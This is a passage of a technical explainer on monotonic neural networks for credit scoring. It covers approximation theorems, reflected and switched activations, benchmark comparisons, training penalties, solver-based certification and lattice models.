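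For an ordinary network, it hardly matters whether developers code repayment or default as 1, because reversing the sign of the output turns one score into the other. In a monotonic ReLU network, however, this choice affects which applicants the lender can tell apart. Scoring default seems better for savings, but a convex default score cannot fit a risk that jumps with the first missed payment and then levels off.

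### Building a curve from steps

The sigmoid escapes the limit because it is convex only up to zero and curves downwards after that. A large weight makes it steep. With savings s in thousands of euros, the unit

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 5)))

outputs 0.007 at €4,500 and 0.993 at €5,500, so it is almost a switch that turns on at €5,000. As the weight grows, the unit approaches a threshold unit, whose output is exactly 0 below a given point and 1 from there on.

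Adding such steps with positive weights gives a staircase that never goes down. For example, √x between 0 and 1 can be approximated by a staircase that starts at 0 and rises by 1/4 where √x reaches 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. This staircase is never more than 1/8 away from the curve. Four threshold units therefore achieve the same maximum error as the best constrained ReLU network of any size, and forty units reduce it to 1/80. The same method works for every continuous curve that never falls, because each step goes up and so has a positive weight.

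Coding savings as yes-or-no bands also uses steps, but the modeler places them by hand. This lets even a ReLU network learn diminishing returns, though the network is still limited in how it can combine savings with other inputs.

### Several inputs need several layers

With two or more inputs, one hidden layer is no longer enough. The following example adds a fourth point to one from Mikulincer and Reichman. Suppose savings and tenure both run from 0 to 2, and a lender wants a score of 1 for an applicant with (1, 1) and 0 for applicants with (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0).

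Consider a hidden unit with weights w₁, w₂ ≥ 0 and bias b. Its sums for (2, 0) and (0, 2) are 2w₁ + b and 2w₂ + b. The larger of these is at least w₁ + w₂ + b, its sum for (1, 1), and the smaller is at least b, its sum for (0, 0). For any activation function that never falls, the unit's outputs for (2, 0) and (0, 2) therefore add up to at least as much as its outputs for (1, 1) and (0, 0). Positive output weights carry this over to the score f:

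f(2, 0) + f(0, 2) ≥ f(1, 1) + f(0, 0).

The lender's scores would require 0 ≥ 1. A second hidden layer solves the problem. Two threshold units in the first layer test whether savings and tenure are each at least 1, and a unit in the second layer switches on only if both are.

Daniels and Velikova (2010), in *Monotone and partially monotone neural networks*, gave the first general answer to how many layers are enough to approximate every monotone function. They showed that sigmoid networks with positive weights and at most k hidden layers can approximate any continuous function of k inputs that never decreases in any of them, to any desired accuracy at every point of a closed and bounded region. Families of networks with this property are called universal approximators.

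Runje and Shankaranarayana reprint the proof, which adds one input at a time. The staircase handles a single input. For more inputs, the proof uses g, the shortest job tenure at which an applicant reaches a score level v, given the other inputs. Higher savings never lengthen that tenure, so −g never falls as savings rise. Because −g has one input fewer than the score, a network with k − 1 hidden layers can approximate it. A unit in one further layer adds the applicant's actual tenure to −g and switches on if the sum is positive, which means the score has reached v. Summing these units over many closely spaced levels gives the whole function. Tenure enters at the last hidden layer, so the network needs a connection that skips the earlier ones.

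The theorem asks for more layers as inputs are added. Mikulincer and Reichman removed this dependence for threshold units. They prove that a network of depth four, meaning three hidden layers and an output layer, can approximate any continuous monotone function on the unit cube. Their construction amounts to scoring by reference cases:

1. The first layer compares the applicant with each reference case, one input at a time.
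2. The second layer finds the reference cases that the applicant equals or exceeds in every input.
3. The third layer and the output give the applicant the highest score among those cases.

On a fine enough grid of reference cases, the error is as small as one wants.

They thought it plausible that three hidden layers also suffice with sigmoids, but left the question open. Sartor and colleagues have since proved a more general result that covers sigmoids. *Comparison of universal approximators incorporating partial monotonicity by structure* (Minin, Velikova and colleagues, 2010) shows that networks of this type can also approximate partially monotone functions, in which some inputs are free.

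These theorems show that a suitable network exists, but it can be extremely large. Suppose the score depends on seven inputs between 0 and 1, and the difference in score between any two points is at most the distance between them. For an error of at most 0.1, Mikulincer and Reichman's formula gives about 82 billion units. This is an upper limit for the worst case, and a smooth score may need very few.

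Some functions require many more units when weights must be positive. Consider n applicants, each at least as strong as the previous one in every input and with a higher score. A threshold unit with positive weights that switches on for one applicant stays on for all the stronger ones, so it can separate only one neighbouring pair. The first layer therefore needs about n units, while a threshold network with unrestricted weights can reproduce the n scores with a number of units that grows roughly as √n.

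The gap in size between networks with and without negative weights can be far larger, even when the function itself never falls. Mikulincer and Reichman construct a monotone function of d inputs from Éva Tardos's work on graphs. An unrestricted threshold network can approximate it to any fixed accuracy with a number of units that grows as a power of d. A monotone threshold network, which has no negative weights, needs at least e^(d^α) units to keep its error below 1/2 everywhere, for some unspecified α > 0. Nothing suggests that credit scores resemble this function, and Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether sigmoid networks have a similar gap.

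### What bounded activations cost

The sigmoid's slope peaks at 0.25 at zero and falls quickly on both sides. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes along each path, so the gradients that reach the early layers can become too small to train them. This vanishing gradient problem also affects ordinary sigmoid networks.

Positive weights make saturation worse because the sums start far from zero. For hidden layers of 128 units, a common rule draws the starting weights between −0.153 and 0.153. Taking their absolute values gives an average weight of about 0.077. If the first layer's outputs average 0.5, the sums in the second layer are around 4.9, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.007. In the third layer, the sums are around 9.7 and the slope is 0.00006, so the units are almost completely saturated before training starts.

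Sartor and colleagues measured the effect on networks of this width, which had to learn the curve x + cos x. They averaged the size of the gradients at the start over 20 random initializations:

| Network with non-negative weights | 4 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.0019 | 0.00099 |
| ReLU | 3.54 | 3,311 |

In a six-layer sigmoid network, the problem was worst in the first layers, which received extremely small gradients. The average for sigmoids does not show this. With ReLU6, a bounded activation that caps ReLU at 6, every gradient was exactly zero and the network could not learn. ReLU has the opposite problem, because its outputs and gradients grow from layer to layer. After training, the sigmoid network followed the curve, which the ReLU network could not do, but the sigmoid network learned more slowly than an unconstrained network.

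The approximation proofs are little help with training because they rely on sigmoids so steep that they are nearly vertical steps. Such sigmoids are flat almost everywhere, so their gradients provide almost no information about where to move them.

Bounded activations have another drawback outside the range of the training data, because a weighted sum of bounded units is itself bounded. The small tanh network used to illustrate the weight transformation has output weights of 1.5 and 0.135, so its log-odds can never exceed 1.635, a probability of 84%, whatever the applicant's savings. Training can raise this limit but not remove it, and the score flattens as it approaches the limit. For savings this is mostly harmless, since few lenders need to distinguish €5 million from €6 million. It matters more for inputs that are only allowed to lower the score. An applicant who asks for ten times the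 largest loan in the data may get almost the same score as the person who took out that loan.

Bounded networks can still be useful despite these problems. In the comparisons by Sartor and colleagues, a plain sigmoid network with non-negative weights was almost as accurate as the best method at predicting loan defaults (65.2% against 65.4%) and reoffending among the Florida defendants (69.3% against 69.5%). It did clearly worse on heart disease (89% against 94%) and on fuel economy, where its mean squared error was 10.31 against 7.34. Runje and Shankaranarayana's statement that such networks do not converge to a good solution is therefore too strong as a general rule, at least for small tabular datasets like these.

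### Whether the activation has to be bounded

Bounded activations were long the standard advice, and they are sufficient but not necessary. The convexity proof applies only when every activation function curves upwards. For the proof not to apply, a network needs some part that curves downwards, and that part can be unbounded. Sill's earlier network of maxima and minima works this way. None of its parts is bounded, and it can approximate every continuous monotone function on the unit cube. Sartor and colleagues prove that ordinary layers can do the same with ReLU if some of them use a version that is flat on the right instead of the left.

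## Doing without bounded activations

ReLU itself can supply the part that curves downwards if it is turned around. The point reflection of an activation function σ is

σ*(y) = −σ(−y).

Reflecting an activation σ(y) to get −σ(−y) rotates its graph by half a turn about the origin. The reflection of ReLU is min(0, y), which rises with slope 1 up to zero and is flat after that. If the original activation never falls, neither does its reflection, because the two minus signs cancel. But the reflection levels off on the opposite side and curves the opposite way.

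### A ramp from two ReLUs

Let s be savings in thousands of euros. A first unit computes h = ReLU(s − 2), and a second, reflected unit computes min(0, h − 3). Adding 3 at the end gives:

| Savings s | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = ReLU(s − 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| min(0, h − 3) + 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The result is flat up to €2,000, rises until €5,000 and is then flat again. Neither activation is bounded and every weight is 1, but together they form a bounded ramp. A larger weight makes the ramp steeper. With h = ReLU(30(s − 5)), the whole rise happens between €5,000 and €5,100, so the function is almost a threshold unit.

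A network with positive weights and only reflected units can represent only concave functions, so it could learn diminishing returns to savings but not increasing ones.

### Three activations in one layer

Runje and Shankaranarayana split the units of each layer into three groups. One group uses a convex activation such as ReLU, another uses its point reflection, and the third uses a bounded activation made by joining a piece of each. For ReLU, the bounded version equals its input between −1 and 1 and is constant outside that range. The weights have fixed signs, as before, and the developer chooses the size of each group in advance.

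That choice also gives some control over the shape of the learned function. A lender who is sure that savings bring constant or diminishing returns could use only reflected units.

Runje and Shankaranarayana describe the bounded units as crucial, but this is true only of networks with one hidden layer. Without bounded units, the output of such a network is the sum of a convex curve and a concave curve, neither of which ever falls. The convex curve is steepest at the right end of the range and the concave curve at the left end, so the output's slope at any point is at most the sum of its slopes at the two ends. The cubic curve x³ between −1 and 1 satisfies this limit because it is steep at both ends, but an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends violates it. With two hidden layers the restriction disappears, because a ReLU unit can feed a reflected ReLU unit to form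 a ramp that is flat at both ends.

Their proof of universal approximation sets the number of convex and concave units to zero, shows that the bounded units can imitate a threshold, and then applies Daniels and Velikova's theorem for sigmoid networks. It therefore does not show what the unbounded units contribute, and it keeps that theorem's limit on depth, which grows with the number of inputs. In their experiments, the networks that trained most easily and predicted best consisted mostly of unbounded units and had far fewer layers than that limit.

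### Four layers that level off on alternate sides

Sartor and colleagues closed this gap between proof and practice with a theorem about networks that have non-negative weights, three hidden layers and an output layer. These networks can match any non-decreasing function at any finite set of points, as closely as one wants, if the activations never decrease and the hidden layers level off on alternating sides (left, right, left or right, left, right). Each activation needs to level off on only one side, so ReLU, reflected ReLU, ReLU is enough. Building each threshold from two ReLU layers would have given a weaker result, with six hidden layers instead of three.

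The proof constructs the network one layer at a time. Take three applicants, with savings and job tenure on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Applicant | Savings | Tenure | Score wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bo | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cem | 1 | 1 | 4 |

1. **Half-spaces.** For every pair with different scores, the first layer has a unit that separates the higher-scoring applicant from the lower-scoring one. This is always possible with non-negative weights. The higher-scoring applicant must be ahead in at least one input, or the wanted scores would break the monotonicity rule. Tenure above 0.5 separates both Bo and Cem from Ada, and savings above 0.5 separate Cem from Bo.
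2. **Intersections.** For each applicant, a second-layer unit marks a region that contains that applicant and nobody with a higher score. It is the region where none of the relevant first-layer units is on. Ada's region is tenure of at most 0.5, and Bo's is savings of at most 0.5.
3. **Level sets.** For each applicant, a third-layer unit switches on outside the regions of everyone with a lower score. Among the three applicants, it is on for exactly those who should score at least as high. Bo's unit is on for Bo and Cem, and Cem's only for Cem.
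4. **Telescoping sum.** The output starts at the lowest score and adds the difference to the next score for each unit that is on. Cem gets 1 + (2 − 1) + (4 − 2) = 4. The scores are in ascending order, so every difference is a non-negative weight.

The alternation matters in the second and third steps. A unit can test whether several conditions all hold only if any failed condition moves its sum towards the flat side of its activation. First-layer ReLU outputs are zero or positive, so a failure raises the sum in the second layer, whose activation must therefore be flat on the right. Second-layer outputs are zero or negative, so a failure lowers the sum in the third layer, whose activation must be flat on the left.

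For the three applicants, the complete network is short. Write t for tenure and s for savings, and let

p = min(0, 10 · ReLU(t − 0.5) − 1) and q = min(0, 10 · ReLU(s − 0.5) − 1).

Each is −1 if the input is at most 0.5 and 0 if it is at least 0.6. The score is

1 + ReLU(p + 1) + 2 · ReLU(p + q + 1).

This gives 1 for Ada, 2 for Bo and 4 for Cem, with no negative weight anywhere.

Matching a finite set of points is enough to approximate a continuous function everywhere in a bounded region. Suppose the network is correct at the corners of a fine grid. Any other applicant lies between a lower and an upper corner, and both the network and the true function must score that applicant between the values at those corners. The error is therefore at most the difference between the two values, which shrinks as the grid gets finer. The theorem also extends to free inputs such as age, because a free input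 is equivalent to two copies of itself, one that can only raise the score as it increases and one that can only lower it.

The proof constructs an impractically large network, with one first-layer unit for each pair of points, or 499,500 units for 1,000 points with different scores. Mikulincer and Reichman's threshold network needs only 9,000 hidden units in total for 1,000 points with seven inputs.

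Strict alternation also limits the score. In the example, the score can never exceed 4, however large the applicant's savings. More generally, if whole layers alternate between ReLU and its reflection, every output from the second hidden layer onwards stays between two finite limits. Although none of its activations is bounded, such a network flattens outside the range of the data, much as a sigmoid network does. To follow a trend beyond that range, a network needs both kinds of unit in the same layer.

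### Making every weight negative

The theorem has an odd consequence. ReLU networks with only non-negative weights cannot approximate every monotone function, but those with only non-positive weights can.

Two adjacent layers of non-positive weights preserve order, because the second reversal undoes the first. Write the weights as −W and −V, where W and V have no negative entries. Then

−V · σ(−Wx + b) = V · (−σ(−(Wx − b))) = V · σ*(Wx − b).

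The two minus signs turn σ(x) into its reflection, −σ(−x), and the bias changes sign. For example, −2 · ReLU(−3s + 6) equals 2 · min(0, 3s − 6). Both are −6 at s = 1 and 0 at s = 4.

A network with four layers of non-positive weights and ReLU between them can be rewritten with non-negative weights. Flipping the signs in layers one and two reflects the activation between them, and flipping the signs in layers three and four does the same there, while the middle activation stays the same. The activations are then reflected ReLU, ReLU, reflected ReLU, which is one of the two patterns in the theorem.

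With an odd number of weight layers, the output would fall as savings rise, so a developer would use an even number or negate each input.

These networks are hard to initialize. If all the biases start at zero and all the inputs are positive, every sum in the first layer is negative, every ReLU outputs zero, and no weight receives a gradient. If all the inputs are negative, the same thing happens one layer later. Sartor and colleagues therefore warn that the biases need carefully chosen starting values.

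### Letting the sign choose the activation

Their practical proposal avoids both this problem and the choice of which layers to reflect. It splits the weight matrix W into its positive part W⁺ = max(W, 0) and its negative part W⁻ = min(W, 0), and computes

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where x stands for the values that reach the layer. They call this an activation switch.

To check that it is monotone, look at a single weight w and a single value x. If w is positive, the contribution is w · σ(x), which never falls as x rises. If w is negative, the contribution is w · σ(−x). Here σ(−x) never rises as x rises, and multiplying by a negative number reverses that, so the contribution again never falls. With ReLU and two weights of opposite sign:

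| | x = −2 | x = 0 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| w = −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A negative weight thus acts like a positive weight of the same size applied to the reflected activation, since w · σ(−x) = |w| · σ*(x). The sign of a raw weight now determines which activation the connection uses rather than whether the input raises or lowers the output, and training can change the sign.

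The layer needs no weight transformation because every raw weight is allowed. If the transformation τ is the absolute value, the weights 0.5 and −0.5 produce the same network, while in the switch, a weight that passes through zero moves smoothly from one activation to the other. Since a weight's sign can no longer mark inputs that may only lower the score, a developer has to negate those inputs, for example by entering the negative of the loan amount.

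A second version applies the switch before the activation, computing σ(W⁺x + b) − σ(W⁻x + b). If all of a unit's weights are positive, its output is the ordinary activation minus a constant, and if all are negative, it is the reflected activation plus a constant. The block can therefore reproduce either layer in the theorem, so four blocks are enough for universal approximation.

Ordinary random starting weights work for the switch, because half of them stay negative. In the test on x + cos x where the sigmoid networks' gradients vanished, the switch's average starting gradient grew more than 100-fold, from 0.010 with four hidden layers to 1.259 with ten. That is far less growth than with ReLU and non-negative weights. The switch learned the curve faster than the sigmoid network and almost as fast as an unconstrained one when the layers had 256 units.

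### Accuracy on five datasets

Researchers usually compare monotonic networks on the same five datasets:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Inputs | Constrained inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | 13 | Four counts of earlier offences |
| Loan Defaulter | Default on a loan | 28 | Bankruptcies, debt-to-income ratio, credit score, length of employment, income |
| Blog Feedback | Comments on a post in the next 24 hours | 276 | Eight |
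| Auto MPG | Miles per gallon | 7 | Weight, engine displacement, horsepower |
| Heart Disease | Presence of heart disease | 13 | Blood pressure, cholesterol |

Sartor and colleagues took the prepared data and most of the training settings from Runje and Shankaranarayana and tuned only the network for Blog Feedback. Their small networks had two or three monotonic layers of 3 to 16 units, and the free inputs passed through separate layers first. The table shows part of their results and includes the network from *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023), which guarantees monotonicity by limiting how steep the function can be.

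| Method | COMPAS, accuracy | Loan Defaulter, accuracy | Blog Feedback, root mean squared error | Auto MPG, mean squared error | Heart Disease, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, non-negative weights | 69.3% | 65.2% | 0.154 | 10.31 | 89% |
| Three activations per layer | 69.2% | 65.3% | 0.154 | 8.37 | 89% |
| Limited steepness | 69.3% | 65.4% | 0.160 | 7.58 | 90% |
| Activation switch | 69.5% | 65.4% | 0.149 | 7.34 | 94% |

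The activation switch is best or tied for best on every dataset, including against five other methods not shown. But most of the differences are tiny, and the simplest method's figures show that these differences are fragile.

In the 2023 table by Runje and Shankaranarayana, a plain network with non-negative weights scores 67.3% on COMPAS, almost two points below the 69.2% of their three-activation layer. In the 2025 table, the plain network's score rises to 69.3%, slightly ahead of the three-activation layer, whose score is unchanged. The plain network's error on Blog Feedback also falls, from 0.168 to 0.154, which matches the three-activation layer's error.

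The two baselines may be different kinds of network. The 67.3% comes from *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020), which gives the plain network the same structure as its own ReLU networks and does not mention sigmoids. If the plain network used ReLU, it could only learn convex functions, so beating it is little evidence of an advantage over sigmoid networks. The 2025 baseline does use sigmoids, and the three-activation layer clearly outperforms it only on Auto MPG.

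The tables also mix different ways of averaging. Runje and Shankaranarayana trained each network ten times and reported the mean of the best five runs. If the ten results follow a bell curve, the best five average about 0.74 standard deviations above the mean of all ten and vary less than all ten do. On COMPAS, this would put the mean of all ten runs near 69.0%. Liu and colleagues averaged three runs, and Sartor and colleagues averaged several but do not say how many.

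Even without these problems, the COMPAS differences would be too small to rank the methods. The test set has 1,235 people, so the 0.2 points between the activation switch and the sigmoid network amount to two or three people. The margin of ±0.1 points that Sartor and colleagues report covers only the variation between training runs. Drawing a different 1,235 people would typically move either accuracy by about 1.3 points. (Because both methods face the same people, the difference between them would move less, but still by more than 0.2 points unless they disagreed about very few.)

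The dataset may not contain much more to learn. Nolte and colleagues reached 69.3% on COMPAS with a network of 37 parameters, while Liu and colleagues reached 68.8% with 23,112. On the loan data, Runje and Shankaranarayana needed only 177 parameters to reach 65.3%.

Auto MPG and Heart Disease show larger gaps, which are the best evidence in the table that the activation switch improves accuracy. But both datasets are small. Auto MPG has 398 cars, with about 80 in the test set, and the comparison appears to use a single train-test split.

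A newer comparison suggests how much that split can matter. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) replaces the weights with trainable curves that can only rise, and tests this design on 21 different splits. Its error on Auto MPG was 6.7 ± 4.2, a variation larger than the 3.0 gap between the sigmoid network and the activation switch in the 2025 table.

Krasnov and colleagues found similarly small differences on the other datasets. Their network scored 69.6% on COMPAS, and its closest rival, from Igel's *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024), scored 69.5%. Igel's network smooths the maxima and minima in Sill's design so that more of the weights receive a gradient. It scored higher on Heart Disease, 91.3% to 89.6%. Sartor and colleagues had left Igel's network out of their table, and Krasnov and colleagues seem to have left out the activation switch,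 so neither comparison shows which of these two methods is better.

The benchmarks indicate that the activation switch is at least as accurate as the older designs on these datasets and is easier to train than a deep sigmoid network. They do not establish that it or any other recent design is more accurate in general.

### Activations that never level off

The theorem does not cover activations that do not level off on either side. The best-known example is leaky ReLU, which equals y when the sum y is positive and αy when it is negative, where α is a small positive number such as 0.01. Developers like it because its slope is never zero, so a unit cannot stop learning altogether. Sartor and colleagues left open whether monotonic networks of this kind can use such activations.

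Earlier results already imply that monotonic networks with a single input can do without bounded activations. *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation* (2022) cites a proof by Duan and colleagues that leaky ReLU networks with one unit per layer can approximate every continuous monotone function between 0 and 1. *New advances in universal approximation with neural networks of minimal width* (2024) shows that these networks can exactly fit any strictly monotone function made of finitely many straight pieces. The networks may contain negative weights, but when the function is increasing, the number of negative weights is even, so reflecting some of the activations makes all the weights positive.

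For several inputs, no published answer seems to exist. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, still get around the convexity of ReLU by adding maxima and minima. But the ramp from the start of this section settles much of the question. Let σ be leaky ReLU and define

r(y) = σ*(σ(y) − 1) + 1.

This function has slope 1 between 0 and 1 and slope α everywhere else. Applying it k times leaves the middle unchanged and reduces the outer slopes to αᵏ. As k grows, the result gets arbitrarily close, within any bounded range, to a ramp that is flat on both sides. Such ramps are bounded activations, so the theorem applies to them. Leaky ReLU and its reflection, with non-negative weights, can therefore approximate every continuous monotone function of any number of inputs if the network is deep enough.

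A network with a fixed number of layers cannot closely approximate every monotonic score, however many units each layer has. With L hidden layers, each path from savings to the score passes through L activations, each with a slope between α and 1, so the steepest part of the score can be at most 1/αᴸ times as steep as the flattest part. If the true score is flat up to €5,000 and then rises, the network's score has to rise a little on the flat part too. With α = 0.01 and three hidden layers, the permitted ratio is a million to one, so a lender would never notice this error.

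## Penalties and checks compared with a built-in guarantee

All the designs so far build the rule into the network. A developer can also take an ordinary network and either discourage reversals during training or search for them afterwards. That is enough if a lender only wants steadier predictions, because a few remaining reversals do little harm. But if the lender must keep the rule for every applicant, a reversal rate of 0.1% still means that savings count against 500 people in half a million, and none of them can tell from their own score. The lender doesn't know who will apply next, so it needs a guarantee that covers every possible application.

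Bank regulation gives a weaker reason to want a guarantee. *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks* (Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela, 2024) cites the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, which requires banks' internal rating models to give plausible and intuitive estimates. A score that falls as credit history improves would be neither, but this standard is looser than a mathematical proof.

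### Penalising negative slopes

A penalty is a second term in the loss. For savings z and n sampled points x₁ to xₙ, a common form is

loss = prediction error + λ · (1/n) · Σ max(0, −∂f/∂z at xᵢ)².

The penalty is zero where the score rises with savings or stays flat. Where the score falls, the penalty grows with the square of the slope, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce it. The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to remove reversals.

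Penalties can work well. *PenDer* (Gupta, Marla and colleagues, 2021) predicted admission to law schools and penalised negative slopes at the training cases. With an ordinary network, only 44% of test applicants had a predicted chance of admission that never fell as their score on the LSAT (the entrance test) rose. The penalty raised this share to 100% and reduced accuracy only from 75.2% to 74.9%. But this test, too, covers only a finite set of cases.

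A small network shows how a reversal can hide between the sampled points. With savings s in thousands of euros, let the log-odds be

0.4 · ReLU(s) − 0.6 · ReLU(s − 5) + 0.6 · ReLU(s − 5.5).

The slope is 0.4 per €1,000 of savings everywhere except between €5,000 and €5,500, where it is −0.2. If no sampled borrower has savings in that range, the penalty is zero and does nothing to remove the dip. An applicant with €5,500 then scores 1.9, while one with €5,000 scores 2.0. Without the third unit, the score falls everywhere above €5,000, and the penalty is still zero if nobody in the sample has more than that. With more inputs, the gaps between sampled points get larger.

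*CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) defines its penalty as an average over the whole range of inputs, so a value of zero would rule out every reversal. But the average can't be computed exactly for most networks, and Liu and colleagues estimate it from 1,024 new random points at each training step. They found that this always left the lowest slope slightly below zero and changed the formula to correct for it. Squaring is a likely cause, since a slope of −0.001 adds only λ times 0.000001 to the average.

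Polo-Molina and colleagues give the clearest example of a penalty failing. They trained a network of ten tanh units on 30 noisy measurements to predict the temperature of a metal rod whose ends get steadily hotter. The penalty required the predicted temperature to rise over time with a slope of at least 0.1 at each training point, and they accepted a network only once the penalty was zero. A checking algorithm then found 36 points where the slope was too small, and could confirm the rule on only 66.2% of the input range. In one region the predicted temperature fell. They chose this network as an example of failure, and most of their other networks passed. This one also passed after they retrained it with a penalty at the 36 points, and its accuracy barely changed.

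Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025) measure reversals differently in *DIM*. They fit a straight line to the network's predictions for each batch of cases, sort the cases by prediction, and penalise every step where the prediction rises by less than the line. They predicted the number of ride-hailing trips between pairs of Chicago census tracts with four networks, constraining one of five inputs at a time. With the best of five penalty strengths, the mean squared error fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and input, by up to 36%, but the mean absolute error rose in eight.

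These gains are less reliable than they look. For one network and input, the squared error was 14.4 without a penalty, 12.3 at a penalty strength of 0.2 and 21.0 at 0.4. When the error varies that much, the best of five runs will often beat a single run by luck. The method also doesn't test the rule itself, because neighbouring cases in the sorted batch differ in many inputs at once. Salim and colleagues report prediction errors for these networks but not how often they break the rule.

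### Training freely and checking afterwards

A solver can prove things about a trained network that no sample can. Two methods from 2020 use one in different ways:

| | Certification (Liu and colleagues) | Counterexample search (Sivaraman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in | The network, the list of constrained inputs and a permitted range for every input | The same, plus one applicant's data |
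| Returns | The lowest slope anywhere in the range, or a lower bound on it | The worst reversal that involves this applicant, or a proof that there is none |
| Use | Approve the network if the result is zero or more | Correct the applicant's score |
| Reported cost | Under 4 seconds for 100 hidden units, impractical at around 1,000 yes-or-no variables | A few seconds per prediction on small networks |

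Certification relies on every ReLU unit being either on or off. With one hidden layer, the chain-rule formula for the slope in savings then reduces to the sum of vⱼ · wⱼ (output weight times weight on savings) over the units that are on. The solver looks for the lowest slope among the on-off patterns that permitted inputs can produce. This is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers.

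The network 0.4 · ReLU(s) − 0.6 · ReLU(s − 5) has two units, and s is savings in thousands of euros. If the permitted range of savings ends at €10,000, both units can be on, so the lowest slope is −0.2 and the network fails the check. If the range ends at €4,000, the second unit is always off, so the lowest slope is 0.4 and the network passes. The certificate is correct for that range, but it doesn't cover an applicant with €8,000.

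Liu and colleagues train a network with a penalty, check whether it is monotone, and multiply the penalty weight λ by ten until it passes. The certified networks can have many negative weights. In one, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from the constrained inputs to the output were negative, so sign constraints would have excluded it. For deeper networks, they check two layers at a time and require every such pair to be monotone. This is stricter than requiring only the whole network to be monotone, but it keeps the problem small enough to solve.

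Plotting a few curves is a poor substitute for a built-in guarantee. For one defendant in the Florida data, the predicted risk of reoffending rose with each of the four constrained inputs when they were varied one at a time, yet lowering several of them together gave a higher risk. If those inputs are lowered one after another, at least one step must raise the predicted risk and break the rule. The plots did not show that step because they varied each input while the others stayed at the defendant's own values.

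Sivaraman and colleagues leave the network as it is and correct its scores. Searching for any pair that breaks the rule took 48 minutes for one input of a small network on the car data. Searching for reversals for one applicant is much faster, because only that applicant's constrained inputs vary. In the two-unit example, the applicant with €8,000 gets 1.4, but the solver finds that the same person would get 2.0 with €5,000, so the system raises the score to 2.0. Corrected scores never fall as savings rise, because higher savings only add to the lower amounts used for comparison.

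The correction can also go downwards, by giving each applicant the lowest score they would get with the same or higher savings. If the range ends at €10,000, where the network's score is 1.0, the applicant with €5,000 drops from 2.0 to 1.0. Both versions obey the rule, and Sivaraman and colleagues choose the one that fits the training data better. The choice matters to applicants because one version only raises scores and the other only lowers them.

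Retraining the network on the counterexamples reduced their number by 62% on average but rarely to zero, so the solver is still needed. Because the guarantee depends on both the network and the solver, an applicant has no guarantee if the solver runs out of time and the lender uses the uncorrected score.

Both methods depend on ReLU or similar activations because their solvers work with linear formulas. These formulas can represent ReLU exactly but not a sigmoid, although Liu and colleagues suggest enclosing smooth curves between straight pieces. Even for ReLU, Wurm (2026) classifies the check as co-NP-complete in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but unless P = NP, no method can quickly rule out counterexamples for every network.

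The checker that Polo-Molina and colleagues used on the metal rod handles smooth activations such as tanh. It needs an upper limit L on how fast the slope can change. If the slope at a point is 0.5 and L is 2, the slope must stay positive within a distance of 0.25. The checker adds points until these neighbourhoods cover the whole range. It took 423 steps for a network that rates job candidates on four test scores. The worst case under their formula is about 33,000 steps for that network, and about 280 million for one with seven inputs and the same limits.

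### Two other built-in designs

A lattice model is a look-up table that interpolates between its entries. With two inputs scaled from 0 to 1, savings u and job tenure v, the smallest table has four corner values, c₀₀, c₁₀, c₀₁ and c₁₁. The slope in savings is (1 − v) · (c₁₀ − c₀₀) + v · (c₁₁ − c₀₁), which cannot be negative if c₁₀ is at least c₀₀ and c₁₁ is at least c₀₁. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) imposes this order on every pair of adjacent entries, and on the curves that rescale each input beforehand. The main limit is size. Gupta and colleagues point out that ten inputs with 20 values each need about 10 trillion entries. Developers therefore combine many small lattices that each use a few inputs. *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) describes how deep lattice networks stack layers that each preserve order. A lattice can also satisfy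 the rule by ignoring an input, as in the law school test, where its predictions did not change with the LSAT score.

The network in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* starts from a function g whose slope in each input stays between −λ and λ, where λ is now a limit that the developer chooses. Scaling down large weights enforces this. Adding λ times each constrained input gives

f(x) = g(x) + λ · (sum of the constrained inputs),

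whose slope in each of those inputs lies between 0 and 2λ. The limit has to apply to each input separately. If it applied to the ordinary length of the vector of slopes, g could not reach −λ in savings and tenure at once, so the score could never be flat in both. The main drawback is the cap of 2λ, which rules out sharper jumps, such as a large rise in risk at the first missed payment, unless the developer chooses a larger λ. The design also needs special activations, which sort values instead of cutting them off, because ReLU flattens too much under these weight limits. Physicists at CERN's LHCb experiment use the network to decide in real time which particle collisions to keep.

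### What can still break a sign constraint

A sign constraint needs neither a permitted range nor a solver. Its proof covers every input, and a prediction takes no more computation than in an ordinary network. But the proof covers only how the network turns its inputs into a score, not what the applicant wrote on the form or what the lender does with the score.

Preprocessing can reverse the order of two applicants' savings before the network receives them. Salim and colleagues rescale each input to run from 0 to 1, separately for the training and test data. Suppose a lender did this for each month's applications, and savings ranged from €0 to €10,000 in May and from €0 to €50,000 in June. Savings of €8,000 in May would become 0.8 and savings of €20,000 in June would become 0.4, so the network would treat the June applicant as having less. The lender can avoid this by setting the scale at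 training and using it for all later applications.

Codes for missing values cause a similar problem. In the older file of German loans, the label "unknown/no savings account" comes after "1,000 DM or more". If a developer numbers the labels in that order, the constraint ensures that an applicant with unknown savings never scores below an otherwise identical one with 1,000 DM or more. When a higher value can only lower the score, as with the loan instalment, coding missing values as −1 gives applicants who leave the field blank the best possible treatment on that input.

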